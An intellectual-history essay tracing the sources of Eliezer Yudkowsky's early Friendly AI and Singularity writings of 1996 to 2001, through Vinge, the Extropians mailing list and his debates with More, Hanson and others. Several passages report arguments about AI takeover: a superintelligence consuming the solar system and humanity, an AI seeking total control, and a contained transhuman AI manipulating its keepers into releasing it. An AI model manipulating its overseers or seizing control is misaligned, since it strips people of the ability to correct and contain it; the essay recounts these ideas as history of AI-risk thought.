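# Intellectual sources of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early Friendly AI writing, 1996 to 2001

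## The writings of 1996 to 2001 and how a debt can be shown

Friendly AI is the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, gave to artificial intelligence that benefits humans and does not harm them, and to the theory of how to build it. He worked towards the theory between 1996 and 2001 in essays, plans and design documents that he put on the web himself and announced on mailing lists. By 2001 he was claiming that machines smarter than humans could arrive within decades, that a machine able to redesign itself could improve very fast, that nobody can foresee much of what comes afterwards, and that the goals of the first such machine may decide whether humanity survives. Some of these ideas were in print before he was born, some were common among the people he argued with online, and some may be his own. Telling them apart requires knowing what he wrote and when, and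 what would show that he got an idea from somebody else.

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published the first of these texts and twenty-one when he published the last. An old Wikipedia biography that Margins reproduces says he was self-taught, did not attend high school and had no formal education in AI. He held no university post. When asked in June 1999 whether he had started building the machine he had been describing, he replied that it was his life goal (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*). By May 2000 he was signing his messages as a member of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, and a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto nanotechnology group.

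On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name. By the time of his later recollections, he no longer wished to answer for the early work, which is one reason to prefer texts and messages from the period.

### Terms

Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, who meant the point at which minds smarter than human arise and human forecasting fails. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) emphasizes the first part, defining the Singularity as the transition at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, ending fifty thousand years of strictly human intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) calls this "the old definition" and adds a goal for activists, the existence of at least one smarter-than-human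 mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. The word could therefore mean either an event or a goal, sometimes on the same page. It has since gained other meanings, and Yudkowsky now says on his website that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it to become smarter. In *The Plan to Singularity*, such a program starts out dumber than a human, redesigns itself, and uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again until it passes the human level.

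"Friendly AI", with a capital F, covers any AI at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term describes behaviour, and Yudkowsky did not want it to imply a particular internal mechanism, such as a copy of the instincts that make humans friendly to each other.

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go past the limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing and ordinary intelligence. In his glossary, Yudkowsky defined a "transhuman" as a mind substantially more able than a human one. He called the difference weak if it resembled the gap between Einstein and an average person, and strong if it resembled the gap between a human and a chimpanzee.

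An upload is a human mind transferred to a computer. The method Yudkowsky presents as the classic one is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A microscopic robot enters the brain and scans a neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, then replaces the neuron and does its job. Once robots have replaced every neuron in turn, the mind is running on a machine. On this account, the person can stay conscious throughout.

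### The texts in order

Most of the dates below come from messages in which Yudkowsky announced a text as he put it online. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced the earliest essay, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced the first design document, and *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced its successor. The 2001 dates come from *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) and the version history at the back of *Creating Friendly AI*. The exact day of the institute's founding comes from a weaker source, a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute (*Yudkowsky*, 2005), though a note in *The Plan to Singularity* confirms the month. Text sizes are given as the size of the web page in kilobytes.

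| Date | Text or event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | "Staring into the Singularity" | Argues that humans cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and urges them to reach the Singularity as fast as possible |
| 7 September 1998 | *Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI), draft | Notes on the design of an AI that enhances itself; 210K and about half complete |
| 1999, with later revisions | *The Plan to Singularity* | A programme for building a seed AI by 2010, or better by 2005, before nanotechnological war can destroy humanity |
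| 18 May 2000 | CaTAI 2.0a | A theory of general intelligence, with the special problems of an AI that modifies itself; 180K |
| 22 July 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, who had met on the Extropians mailing list, found a nonprofit in Atlanta |
| 18 April 2001 | "Friendly AI", open-commentary version | The first circulated text on how to give an AI goals that benefit humans; 740K |
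| 18 May 2001 | Split of CaTAI | The theory of mind becomes *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI), the theory of goals *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI) |
| 15 June 2001 | CFAI 1.0 | The formal launch, together with a set of guidelines for AI developers; 909K |

CaTAI, GISAI and CFAI are better thought of as one document that grew and was then split in two. In September 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he was taking time off from CaTAI to write a small subpaper about Friendly AI. When the subpaper appeared, about eight months later by his count, it was more than twice as long as the rest of CaTAI. Its section numbers still began with 4 because he had meant it as a chapter. A month later he made it a separate work.

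Most of the text of CFAI 1.0 dates from 2001. The version history records 187K in January, 363K in February and 748K by the middle of April, and Yudkowsky was still adding material on 12 June, three days before the launch. He also renamed things, and the April chapter promising "the secret actual definition of Friendliness" had lost the word "secret" by June. A passage in CFAI 1.0 is therefore good evidence of what he thought in the first half of 2001, but not of what he thought when the institute opened. This matters because his view of what a superintelligence would want changed a good deal between the 1998 draft, which has a section headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", and the 2001 book.

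### Stated debt, probable debt and precedent

Evidence that Yudkowsky took an idea from someone comes in different strengths, and it helps to have fixed words for them.

A debt is stated when Yudkowsky named his source. In the announcement of the 1998 draft, for example, he credited Max More, the philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute, with provoking the whole text by challenging the assertion that human-level AI implies smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had tried to write down every principle that would affect the AI's trajectory, and realised that the answer should be a page of its own. More contributed an objection and the design was a reply to it, so even when a debt is this clear, it is necessary to check what the source contributed.

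Yudkowsky gave such credits fairly freely, even when he only half remembered the source. The CFAI glossary describes an AI that, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He thought he had first heard this version from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and qualified the credit with "as I recall". He admitted in a footnote that he could not recall who had suggested a proposed scale of superhuman minds. Since he seems to have had no wish to hide sources, a missing credit is some evidence that there was no debt, but the footnote shows that he also forgot some sources.

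A probable debt is a weaker kind, in which Yudkowsky's idea resembles one current in his circle but he did not credit it at the time. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid chain of improvement, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in the 1960s. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage at length. Yudkowsky certainly knew Vinge's idea by 1998, when *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity". Anyone who had read Vinge's essay had also read Good's central argument, so Yudkowsky very likely learned of it there. His present website names Good as the man who coined "intelligence explosion", but that page dates from long afterwards and cannot show what he knew as a teenager.

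The third grade is precedent, an earlier idea with no sign that Yudkowsky knew of it. In April 1996, seven months before "Staring into the Singularity", Daniel Clemmensen last updated a web document meant to define the Singularity and describe the ways it could come about. Clemmensen later believed the text was lost, until the writer Damien Broderick reposted a saved copy on another mailing list (Broderick, 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*). Both men were interested in the Singularity in 1996, but nothing in Clemmensen's document or in Yudkowsky's announcement connects them. If somebody found a message from 1996 in which Yudkowsky mentioned the page, Clemmensen's document would move up to a stated or probable debt. Anything else in this grade could be revised in the same way.

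### Gaps in the record

"Staring into the Singularity" is the most important essay for the early years and the hardest to date. Surviving copies mention the Singularity Institute and link to its website, but the institute did not exist until July 2000. Yudkowsky must have edited the page after that, and he may have edited it several times before. A passage can be dated to 1996 only if an archived version or a quotation from that time contains it.

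The best-known part of the essay is its opening, about what happens when computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes it nine years after the essay was first published. Yudkowsky's summary in his November 1996 announcement does not mention computing speeds. It lists the "utter incomprehensibility" of smarter beings, the futility of discussing life after the Singularity, and an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Those three points can safely be dated to 1996. The argument from doubling speeds may well be as old, but the announcement is not evidence of that.

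*The Plan to Singularity* is easier to handle because its revisions are visible. The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, with copyright dates of 1999 and 2000, and was last changed on 25 April 2001. According to a note near the top, the founding of the institute has made much of the text obsolete. The text still describes developing the AI as open-source software, with a whole industry growing up around it, but in the note Yudkowsky expects a private research team to do the work.

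CFAI has a precise version history, but the common copy is a later edition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. That edition's reference list includes a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated 2002, after the book came out, and gives a November 2012 access date for one web page. Evidently an editor tidied the references. There is no reason to think the editor changed the argument, but an entry in the list does not by itself prove that Yudkowsky had read the work by June 2001.

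Yudkowsky also tried out many of these ideas on the Extropians list. It was running by August 1991, when the cryptographer Hal Finney joined, as he recalled in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (Finney, 1996). Its first five years are not public. The old list was private, and nobody could forward a message without its author's permission (Freeman, 1996, *History/archive of list*). On 3 August 1996, *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (More, 1996) confirmed that readers had no archive of those years to consult and that a new public one had started a couple of weeks before.

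The public archive of the extropians mailing list begins in 1996, though accounts disagree about the date. More's message of August 1996 and Yudkowsky's of November 1996 are both in it, and Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* also gives 1996 to 2003 as the span of the public copy. *AI Risk Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI posted on the forum LessWrong, drew on an archive that was supposed to run from 1998 to 2003 because earlier messages were thought to be private. A reader who copied the archive then found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it and asked why anyone had called them private. The most likely explanation is that someone remembered the old privacy rule but applied it to the wrong years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors.

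The dates on individual messages can also be wrong. The archive's folder for August 2000 has a listed date range of July 1996 to February 2036 because a few senders' clocks were wrong. When the exact day matters, the replies around a message are a better guide than its own timestamp.

The missing years matter most for tracing the circle's ideas to their origins, since arguments that look new in 1997 may have been old on the private list. They matter less for establishing what Yudkowsky himself read. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, thought the list had started in 1996, and was horrified to learn that there had been five earlier years and that, as he understood it, nobody had kept them. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied that he had kept practically all of the messages from those years. Someone who had been a member before 1996 would hardly have made Yudkowsky's mistake about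 the starting date, so he probably never saw the private discussions as they happened. He could still have picked up their conclusions from people who had taken part, including More and Finney, and this would leave no trace in the public archive.

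## The Extropians mailing list

Extropianism was the version of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More developed from the late 1980s. The name comes from "extropy", a word made up as the opposite of entropy. More defined extropy as a measure of qualities such as intelligence, energy, diversity and growth. He founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell while both were graduate students. The institute published a journal, held conferences and, from 1991, ran an email list. In a 1997 information sheet, it described the list as its most popular service.

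Journalists liked the odder side of the movement. The Observer (1995) described its special handshake, its greeting "Upward and Outward!", and its mix of the free-market thinkers Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek with comic books, cryonics and nanotechnology. The formidable arguers on the list included More, Finney, Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later a well-known economist, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, and Nick Bostrom, whose early papers on superintelligence date from the same years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also lists Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its notable members, but does not indicate how often any of the members wrote.

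### What a newcomer found there

In July 1996, just after the list moved to a new server, More posted the movement's statement of belief, *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), because many newer subscribers might never have read it. It set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Yudkowsky was posting by November, so this is close to what he met as a newcomer.

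Several other positions followed from these. Extropians rejected any natural limit on lifespan and intended to examine every plausible way to conquer death. Preserving the body until medicine could revive it was an interim measure, and uploading was a long-term one. They held that nobody may coerce a person for the good of society or for that person's own protection, so the state should not judge which experiments people could safely perform on themselves. They trusted free markets because they thought no group of experts could understand an economy well enough to run it. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of the air might help with pollution. He wanted "careful and cautious development" of technology, but he also wrote that Extropians preferred surging ahead to stagnating.

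The Extropians' political principle was changing as Yudkowsky arrived. In August 1996 More told the list that self-ownership would replace spontaneous order, and in September he named its parts, including voluntary relationships, free markets, personal responsibility and self-direction. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) did not keep the name self-ownership, but two of its seven principles, open society and self-direction, covered most of what he had meant by it.

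The Singularity was less central to Extropianism than one might expect. Extropians could accept or reject the idea, while Yudkowsky organised his life around it. In the 1996 version, More wrote that accelerating progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a time beyond which nobody could accurately foresee life. The corresponding passage in the 1998 version does not mention the Singularity, and by then More was publicly arguing against the idea.

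### What Yudkowsky brought with him

Yudkowsky had many of these hopes before he joined. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he posted to the list that September, he said he had grown up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. In 1990, when Yudkowsky was about eleven, the science writer Ed Regis published this book about people working on cryonics, space colonies, nanotechnology and uploading. Yudkowsky wanted to walk through his favourite science-fiction worlds as an upload, build his own planet, make his mind faster and free from pain, and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality".

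Yudkowsky says that Vinge's fiction collection *True Names*, which he borrowed from a library, replaced these dreams with the Singularity a few months before he published "Staring into the Singularity". So two books had given him his starting point by 1996. More recommended both in the *Principles* and put Regis's among the ten to read first. When Yudkowsky agrees with the Extropians about uploading or immortality, it is most likely because he and they had read the same things. He credits Regis, but it is hard to show that he got these beliefs from the list, although membership must have reinforced them.

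Yudkowsky is more likely to have absorbed the list's politics. His signature in 1999 included the line "Voting for Libertarians". By 2001 he was describing a possible Friendly superintelligence, the Sysop, that would run all matter in the Solar System like an operating system and prevent anyone from coercing anyone else. Preventing coercion is a very Extropian aim, but More's principles had warned against giving a single authority control over everything. The list's influence here is probable at most, since he could have found the same libertarian ideas elsewhere.

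The list was certainly Yudkowsky's audience, since he announced his texts there. In the exchanges about his AI design, it served mainly as a place to test his ideas. Members raised objections, and he answered them, sometimes at great length, but he seldom changed his conclusions.

### More's challenge, September 1998

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's Singularity and then opened the discussion to the whole list from 6 to 20 September, as he recorded in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his piece in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, More was certain that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly.

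More granted that one could speed up a human-level machine but, borrowing an example from Vinge, pointed out that a very fast dog still cannot play chess. Fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower minds. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it, so he asked why AIs should do better. Large improvements might take years, decades or centuries. Even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world, and institutions would slow it down. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

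Yudkowsky replied on 7 September in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), calling this the best objection anyone had raised. His answer uses three quantities. Power is the raw computing capacity available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence feeds back into efficiency, because a smarter AI can write better code for itself. In a passage that Hanson quoted back to him, he defined a "Transcend Point", at which each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce a further gain at least as large. Below that point the process fizzles out. If each gain brought another only half its size, for example, the gains would total only twice the first.

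An AI's progress at the Transcend Point depends on how much computing power it has to spare. Human programmers might write such wasteful code that a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once it learned to be as efficient as the brain, its old intelligence would take up one per cent of the machine, leaving the rest for further growth. But if the programmers are very good and the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's power, it has little left to gain and could stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky put the upper limit on such a delay at ten years.

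Yudkowsky conceded to More that humans all have roughly the same intelligence, and that this might mark a universal bottleneck. But he argued that human brains, which cannot redesign themselves, are little evidence about a program that can. He also thought that an AI with human-level understanding would already be ahead of humans, because it would combine that understanding with a computer's speed and precision. He guessed that there would be a bottleneck somewhere below the human level, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would rapidly pass the human level.

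This is a real answer to More's first doubt, though it assumes that the AI will come to understand its own architecture, which Yudkowsky expected to be the major obstacle. It is a weaker answer to the second, because he says that the snap will leave the AI smart enough to build its own infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology but does not discuss More's institutions.

The next day Hanson asked where the estimate came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. He argued that human abilities have grown through many small improvements spread over a whole society, and that people find the easy big improvements first. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the seed AI and was explaining how he thought it would work. He argued that a seed AI improves itself, whereas evolution improved humans from outside, and that the history of AI consisted of a few breakthroughs among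 many failures. One of his examples was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb.

Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, namely that most big wins were already behind us and progress now meant collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson argued that if AI really rested on half a dozen insights, a single page listing them could make any reader a good AI programmer. He added that history shows sudden changes in growth rates but no sudden jumps in level. Another member, Peter McCluskey, doubted that the programs Yudkowsky named were big wins at all. Hanson and McCluskey were more convincing here, because Yudkowsky based a general claim on a few contested cases. Yudkowsky's stronger point, that a system improving itself may behave unlike anything in the historical record, is difficult to test against that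 record. He and Hanson were still arguing about it in 2008.

More's challenge had prompted a draft of CaTAI, which Yudkowsky released early for use in the debate. Three days later he told a member about a new section on neural nets. He kept his conclusion after the debate. In August 1999, when Jeff Davis suggested that limited hardware would hold an AI back, Yudkowsky referred him to the same analysis. By then he had settled on one of its two cases, guessing that the first seed AI would be "so massively inefficient" that its hardware would easily support a mind beyond the human level.

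### O'Regan's questions, June and July 1999

Emlyn O'Regan, who had been reading CaTAI, asked whether Yudkowsky would start the AI in a simple two-dimensional world or give it full vision and language at once. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs senses to ground its thoughts but already lives in the richest environment there is, which is code. He praised the vision scientist David Marr, who explained how the brain builds a three-dimensional scene from a flat image in stages, and said the AI needed the equivalent for code.

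A month later O'Regan asked a better question, about how an AI that optimises itself would decide what counts as optimal. He thought the standard must lie outside the code, and getting better at getting better at optimising code seemed circular and empty to him. Hal Finney had asked much the same thing in September 1998, when he questioned what a better machine designed by another machine would be better at. Yudkowsky had told Finney that a superintelligence is defined by its capability to remake the world, which is an outside standard of a sort.

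He gave O'Regan a different answer. The AI would have separate modules for tasks such as analysing causes and combining designs. Each optimisation problem would break into subproblems on which one could measure each module's performance. In EURISKO, he said, applying the rule "examine nearby cases" to the rule "investigate extreme cases" produced a useful new rule, to investigate cases close to extremes. The steps are specific, although the general description sounds circular. He thought the subproblems of self-improvement were varied enough that the AI needed no other kind of problem, although other environments might supply useful analogies.

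Yudkowsky's reply explains how an AI could make progress without going round in circles, but not what would make that progress worth anything to anybody else, which was at least part of what Finney and O'Regan were asking. He conceded nothing and did not say he would revise the draft. His plan was already under way in June, when O'Regan asked how the work was going and Yudkowsky described the open-source approach that carries over into *The Plan to Singularity*. At that time he also wanted a new computer language, and ordinary software that made good use of faster hardware so that the industry would keep producing faster hardware.

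### Enhancing humans or building AI, July and August 1999

The most heated of these exchanges concerned which kind of superhuman mind should come first. A member signing as den Otter wrote that creating a seed superintelligence and hoping for its benevolence was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted to develop uploading instead and upload everyone in the project simultaneously. Paul Hughes (1999) quoted him with approval in *IA vs. AI was* and gave the thread its name. "IA" stands for intelligence amplification, or making humans smarter. Hughes felt he was in the minority and complained that most people on the list treated Moravec and Minsky as heroes. Den Otter was surprised that such fierce individualists would put themselves at a machine's mercy. He had a point, since More's 1996 principles reject the faith that some external force will solve our problems.

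Yudkowsky answered that, at current rates, he expected nanotechnology to become possible in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He argued that den Otter would have to prevent nanotechnological war and hold back AI for decades while waiting for uploading, his preferred technology. Den Otter replied that people could flee from nanotechnology into space, hide from it or even fight it, but could do none of these against a superhuman AI. He said he would use AI only if everything else had failed.

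On 28 July Yudkowsky argued that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI than on uploading. Even on a very pessimistic view, he gave AIs a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, while den Otter had at best a 1 per cent chance of being among the first few people to upload. Yudkowsky also thought that human minds would tolerate redesign badly and might go insane, so even for selfish reasons he would sooner trust an AI than an upload, or than himself. Den Otter objected to the figures, saying that his plan could admit thousands of people and that the rational response to a 90 per cent chance of death is to look for better odds. Neither man derived his numbers from anything, so the ten-to-one ratio is not good evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion. Their more important disagreement was about delay, which Yudkowsky thought would raise the risk of nuclear or nanotechnological disaster by more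 than uploading could ever lower the risk from AI.

They also disagreed about what a superintelligence would want. Den Otter expected it to seek total control, because competitors threaten its hold on resources. In More's view, even vastly powerful beings would gain from cooperation and exchange. Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence", yet put the chance of benevolence towards humans at 50 per cent. The two statements are consistent because by altruism he meant doing what is right, whoever benefits. He had written in September 1998 that he was sure the Powers (Vinge's word for minds vastly beyond the human level) would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for their atoms.

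Davis proposed a middle course in which a cautious team would keep the AI contained, talk to it, adjust its code until it said the right things, and only then give it more hardware. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can design a controllable self-modifying system, and that a transhuman mind could work out which inputs would make its keepers do what it wanted. He was much less worried about AIs with badly designed motives, which he thought could not reach superintelligence.

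*The Plan to Singularity* moved no closer to den Otter's position and still put AI first. Den Otter cannot have introduced Yudkowsky to the fear that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, since Yudkowsky had accepted that possibility ten months earlier and thought the Singularity worth pursuing anyway. About a year after the thread, Yudkowsky began the subpaper on Friendly AI. Den Otter's complaint about merely hoping for benevolence may have contributed to that decision, but in the summer of 1999 Yudkowsky was still defending that hope.

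## Vinge's Singularity and the limit on prediction

The Extropians who argued about the Singularity in 1998 got the idea from Vernor Vinge, who had been rewording it for fifteen years. What Yudkowsky took from Vinge depends partly on which version he had read.

### Vinge's versions, 1983 to 1993

Vinge came to the idea through a difficulty in writing stories. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", about artificially enhanced intelligence. He then tried to write about a human with superhuman intelligence, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected the story with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

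In January 1983 Vinge turned this difficulty into a forecast in "First Word", an opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He concluded that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

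In a comment in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge reused the sentence from *Omni*, but he took out the black hole and described the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He still thought that the world would pass beyond human understanding. But nobody can see into the centre of a black hole, and the new description left open the possibility that someone might find models that worked.

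*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

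Vinge also described how the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the hardware of the early 1990s could be ten billion times weaker than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue it.

Vinge based his expectation of very fast change on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, so animals often adapt no faster than it works. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would bring a similar jump, and that it could work on building a smarter machine.

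Later in the essay, Vinge gave a different reason for thinking the result unintelligible. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrated the distinction with a very fast dog, an example More borrowed in 1998. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought the new era would be too different to fit human ideas of good and evil, which are based on the idea of separate, lasting minds that know each other only through talk and writing.

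### Fast change and unknowable change

The 1993 essay contains two claims, that progress will become very fast and that its outcome will be unknowable. Either could be true without the other. If scientists uploaded a thousand ordinary people and ran their minds a million times faster, the world might change completely in a month, yet a historian with enough time could work out afterwards what had happened. A mind of a better kind might take a century to have much effect and still do things that no human could follow. Vinge often wrote as if the two claims went together, perhaps in part because the word "singularity" suggests both a curve shooting upwards and a point where the equations fail. He later said he had meant only the failure of a simple model, and had never claimed that anything becomes infinite.

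Vinge's statements also varied on how much is unknowable. In a January 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". By September 1998 he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which would still allow a good deal of prediction.

Others separated these claims more carefully than Vinge had. In 1998 Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word "singularity" covered very rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and the impossibility of predicting what follows, and asked Vinge which of them he meant to include in the definition. Vinge answered that the rapid progress was only a plausible side effect. Anders Sandberg used the term "prediction horizon" for the third idea, a date beyond which nobody can foresee or understand much of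 what is going on. Yudkowsky had not yet made such distinctions in 1996. He drew similar ones in 2007, and *FAI FAQ draft*, a later explanation for newcomers, lists an intelligence explosion, an event horizon and accelerating change as three meanings of the word.

### Page 47

On 7 September 1998, the day he answered More's challenge, Yudkowsky also told the list where he had come across Vinge's idea. It was in the library's copy of *True Names*, in the second paragraph on page 47, in the sentence about extrapolation breaking down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." "Staring into the Singularity" followed within months, so he read the passage around the middle of 1996, when he was sixteen or seventeen.

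Yudkowsky stated this debt clearly, naming the book, the page and the paragraph. He was writing two years later and for effect, in a message that ends with a flourish borrowed from Oppenheimer. He may have tidied up the story, as people often do when they describe their conversions, but he had no obvious reason to invent a page number.

The sentence on page 47 covers only the prediction horizon, not speed, dates or the four routes, which Vinge set out in his 1993 essay. Yudkowsky knew the essay by 1998, when he mentioned Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 and said it had been exactly his own guess. It is less clear whether he had read it when he wrote "Staring".

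### What "Staring into the Singularity" repeats and adds

The best evidence of the essay's original contents, besides the announcement of 18 November 1996, is a message of 3 December in which Yudkowsky quoted the essay at some length to defend it against a member signing as Twirlip. Hanson's quotations in September 1998 show that the passage on doubling computer speeds was in the essay by then, seven years before the Papworth article that quotes it.

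Yudkowsky repeated and strengthened Vinge's central claim that technology will create minds smarter than ours and that our models will then fail. Vinge had written on page 47 that new models must be applied. In the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote of "utter incomprehensibility" and futile discussion, which left no room for new models. Vinge never went that far in practice. He enjoyed speculating about life after the Singularity, usually after admitting that he should not.

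The word "Power" is also Vinge's. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of nature differ between regions of the galaxy, called Zones. The vast minds known as Powers can exist only in some Zones, so human characters can have adventures elsewhere. In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hal Finney that Vinge's earlier stories were about intelligence enhancement, that only this novel had Powers that were pure AI, and that a writer who wants to include one needs "a great big Zone". But Yudkowsky used the word for minds that he expected to exist in reality, where no Zone would keep them away from humans.

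Vinge had said it was hard to describe strong superhumanity precisely, and the most original part of Yudkowsky's essay is an attempt to do so. Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious once pointed out, what it can invent, and what it can comprehend. He called the ideas a mind handles as single units "semantic primitives" and the larger ideas it builds from them "semantic structures." Inventing something is harder than comprehending it, much as finding a puzzle's solution is harder than checking it.

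Yudkowsky then imagined a step up in intelligence that he called a Perceptual Transcend. After this step, anything a mind could previously have invented is obvious to it, and anything it could previously have understood is obvious in retrospect. The ideas that one generation of minds had to build from simpler ones become the basic units of thought for the next. A mind one step above ours would take in all human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture.

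Yudkowsky thought that enough computing power would make this fairly easy to engineer, by automating the combinations that people now have to work through consciously. He was less sure that such a mind could think in new kinds of structure. If it could not, one could still make a Power by building the old kinds of structure out of the new primitives. In the worst case, the machine would know by brute force everything we know, and would make progress without any conscious creativity. He admitted he had thought up the idea in about thirty seconds and expected the Powers to find something better.

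Twirlip's objection was a good one. There might be a universal point beyond which smarter minds can't understand anything new in principle. A person with brain damage may fail to understand things that a healthy person understands, but it doesn't follow that some minds could understand things no healthy person can. Any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory, and if human minds are general in this sense, then nothing a Power thinks is beyond us in principle.

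Yudkowsky answered that this was practically irrelevant, because human brains could simulate a Power's primitives only "through billions of years of labor". He seems right that humans couldn't follow a Power's thoughts as it has them. But his answer gives much less support to the claim that nothing about such a mind is foreseeable, since one can know what somebody wants without following their reasoning. A Power that finds all human knowledge obvious also still shares that knowledge with us, so "utter incomprehensibility" is an overstatement even on his own model.

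Yudkowsky did not share Vinge's attitude to the Singularity. Vinge thought that competition between countries and companies made it unavoidable, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at it from a thousand years away than from twenty. Yudkowsky called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning Of Life". He reasoned that we do not know what life is for but a smarter mind could find out, so the sensible goal in the meantime is to create one.

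He also came to disagree with Vinge about the route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing. By September 1998 Yudkowsky expected an AI to come first, because the surgical enhancements he had written about take years and work properly only if they begin in infancy. Earlier, on the day he announced "Staring", he had also announced "Algernon's Law", a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence.

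### The debate of September 1998

Hanson had hoped that the September debate on the list would focus on what Vinge actually claimed. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed early on whether anyone could understand posthumans, and Finney wrote the best post on the question.

Singularity enthusiasts liked to say that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. Finney pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything, so the comparison is not informative unless "understanding" is replaced with something an insect can do. He proposed prediction. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and some people try to catch butterflies, so the butterfly's model of us is correct in this respect. Lice, fleas and cockroaches benefit greatly from living around us while knowing nothing about music or law. In the same way, humans might foresee the simple things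 that matter to them about posthumans without coming close to understanding their inner lives. Finney thought Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be predictions of this kind.

This refutes the strong claim that we can know nothing, but it is less reassuring than it looks because Finney's examples are species that survived us. The louse adapted to its host over many generations. The dodo also had a model of large animals, but that model was wrong about humans.

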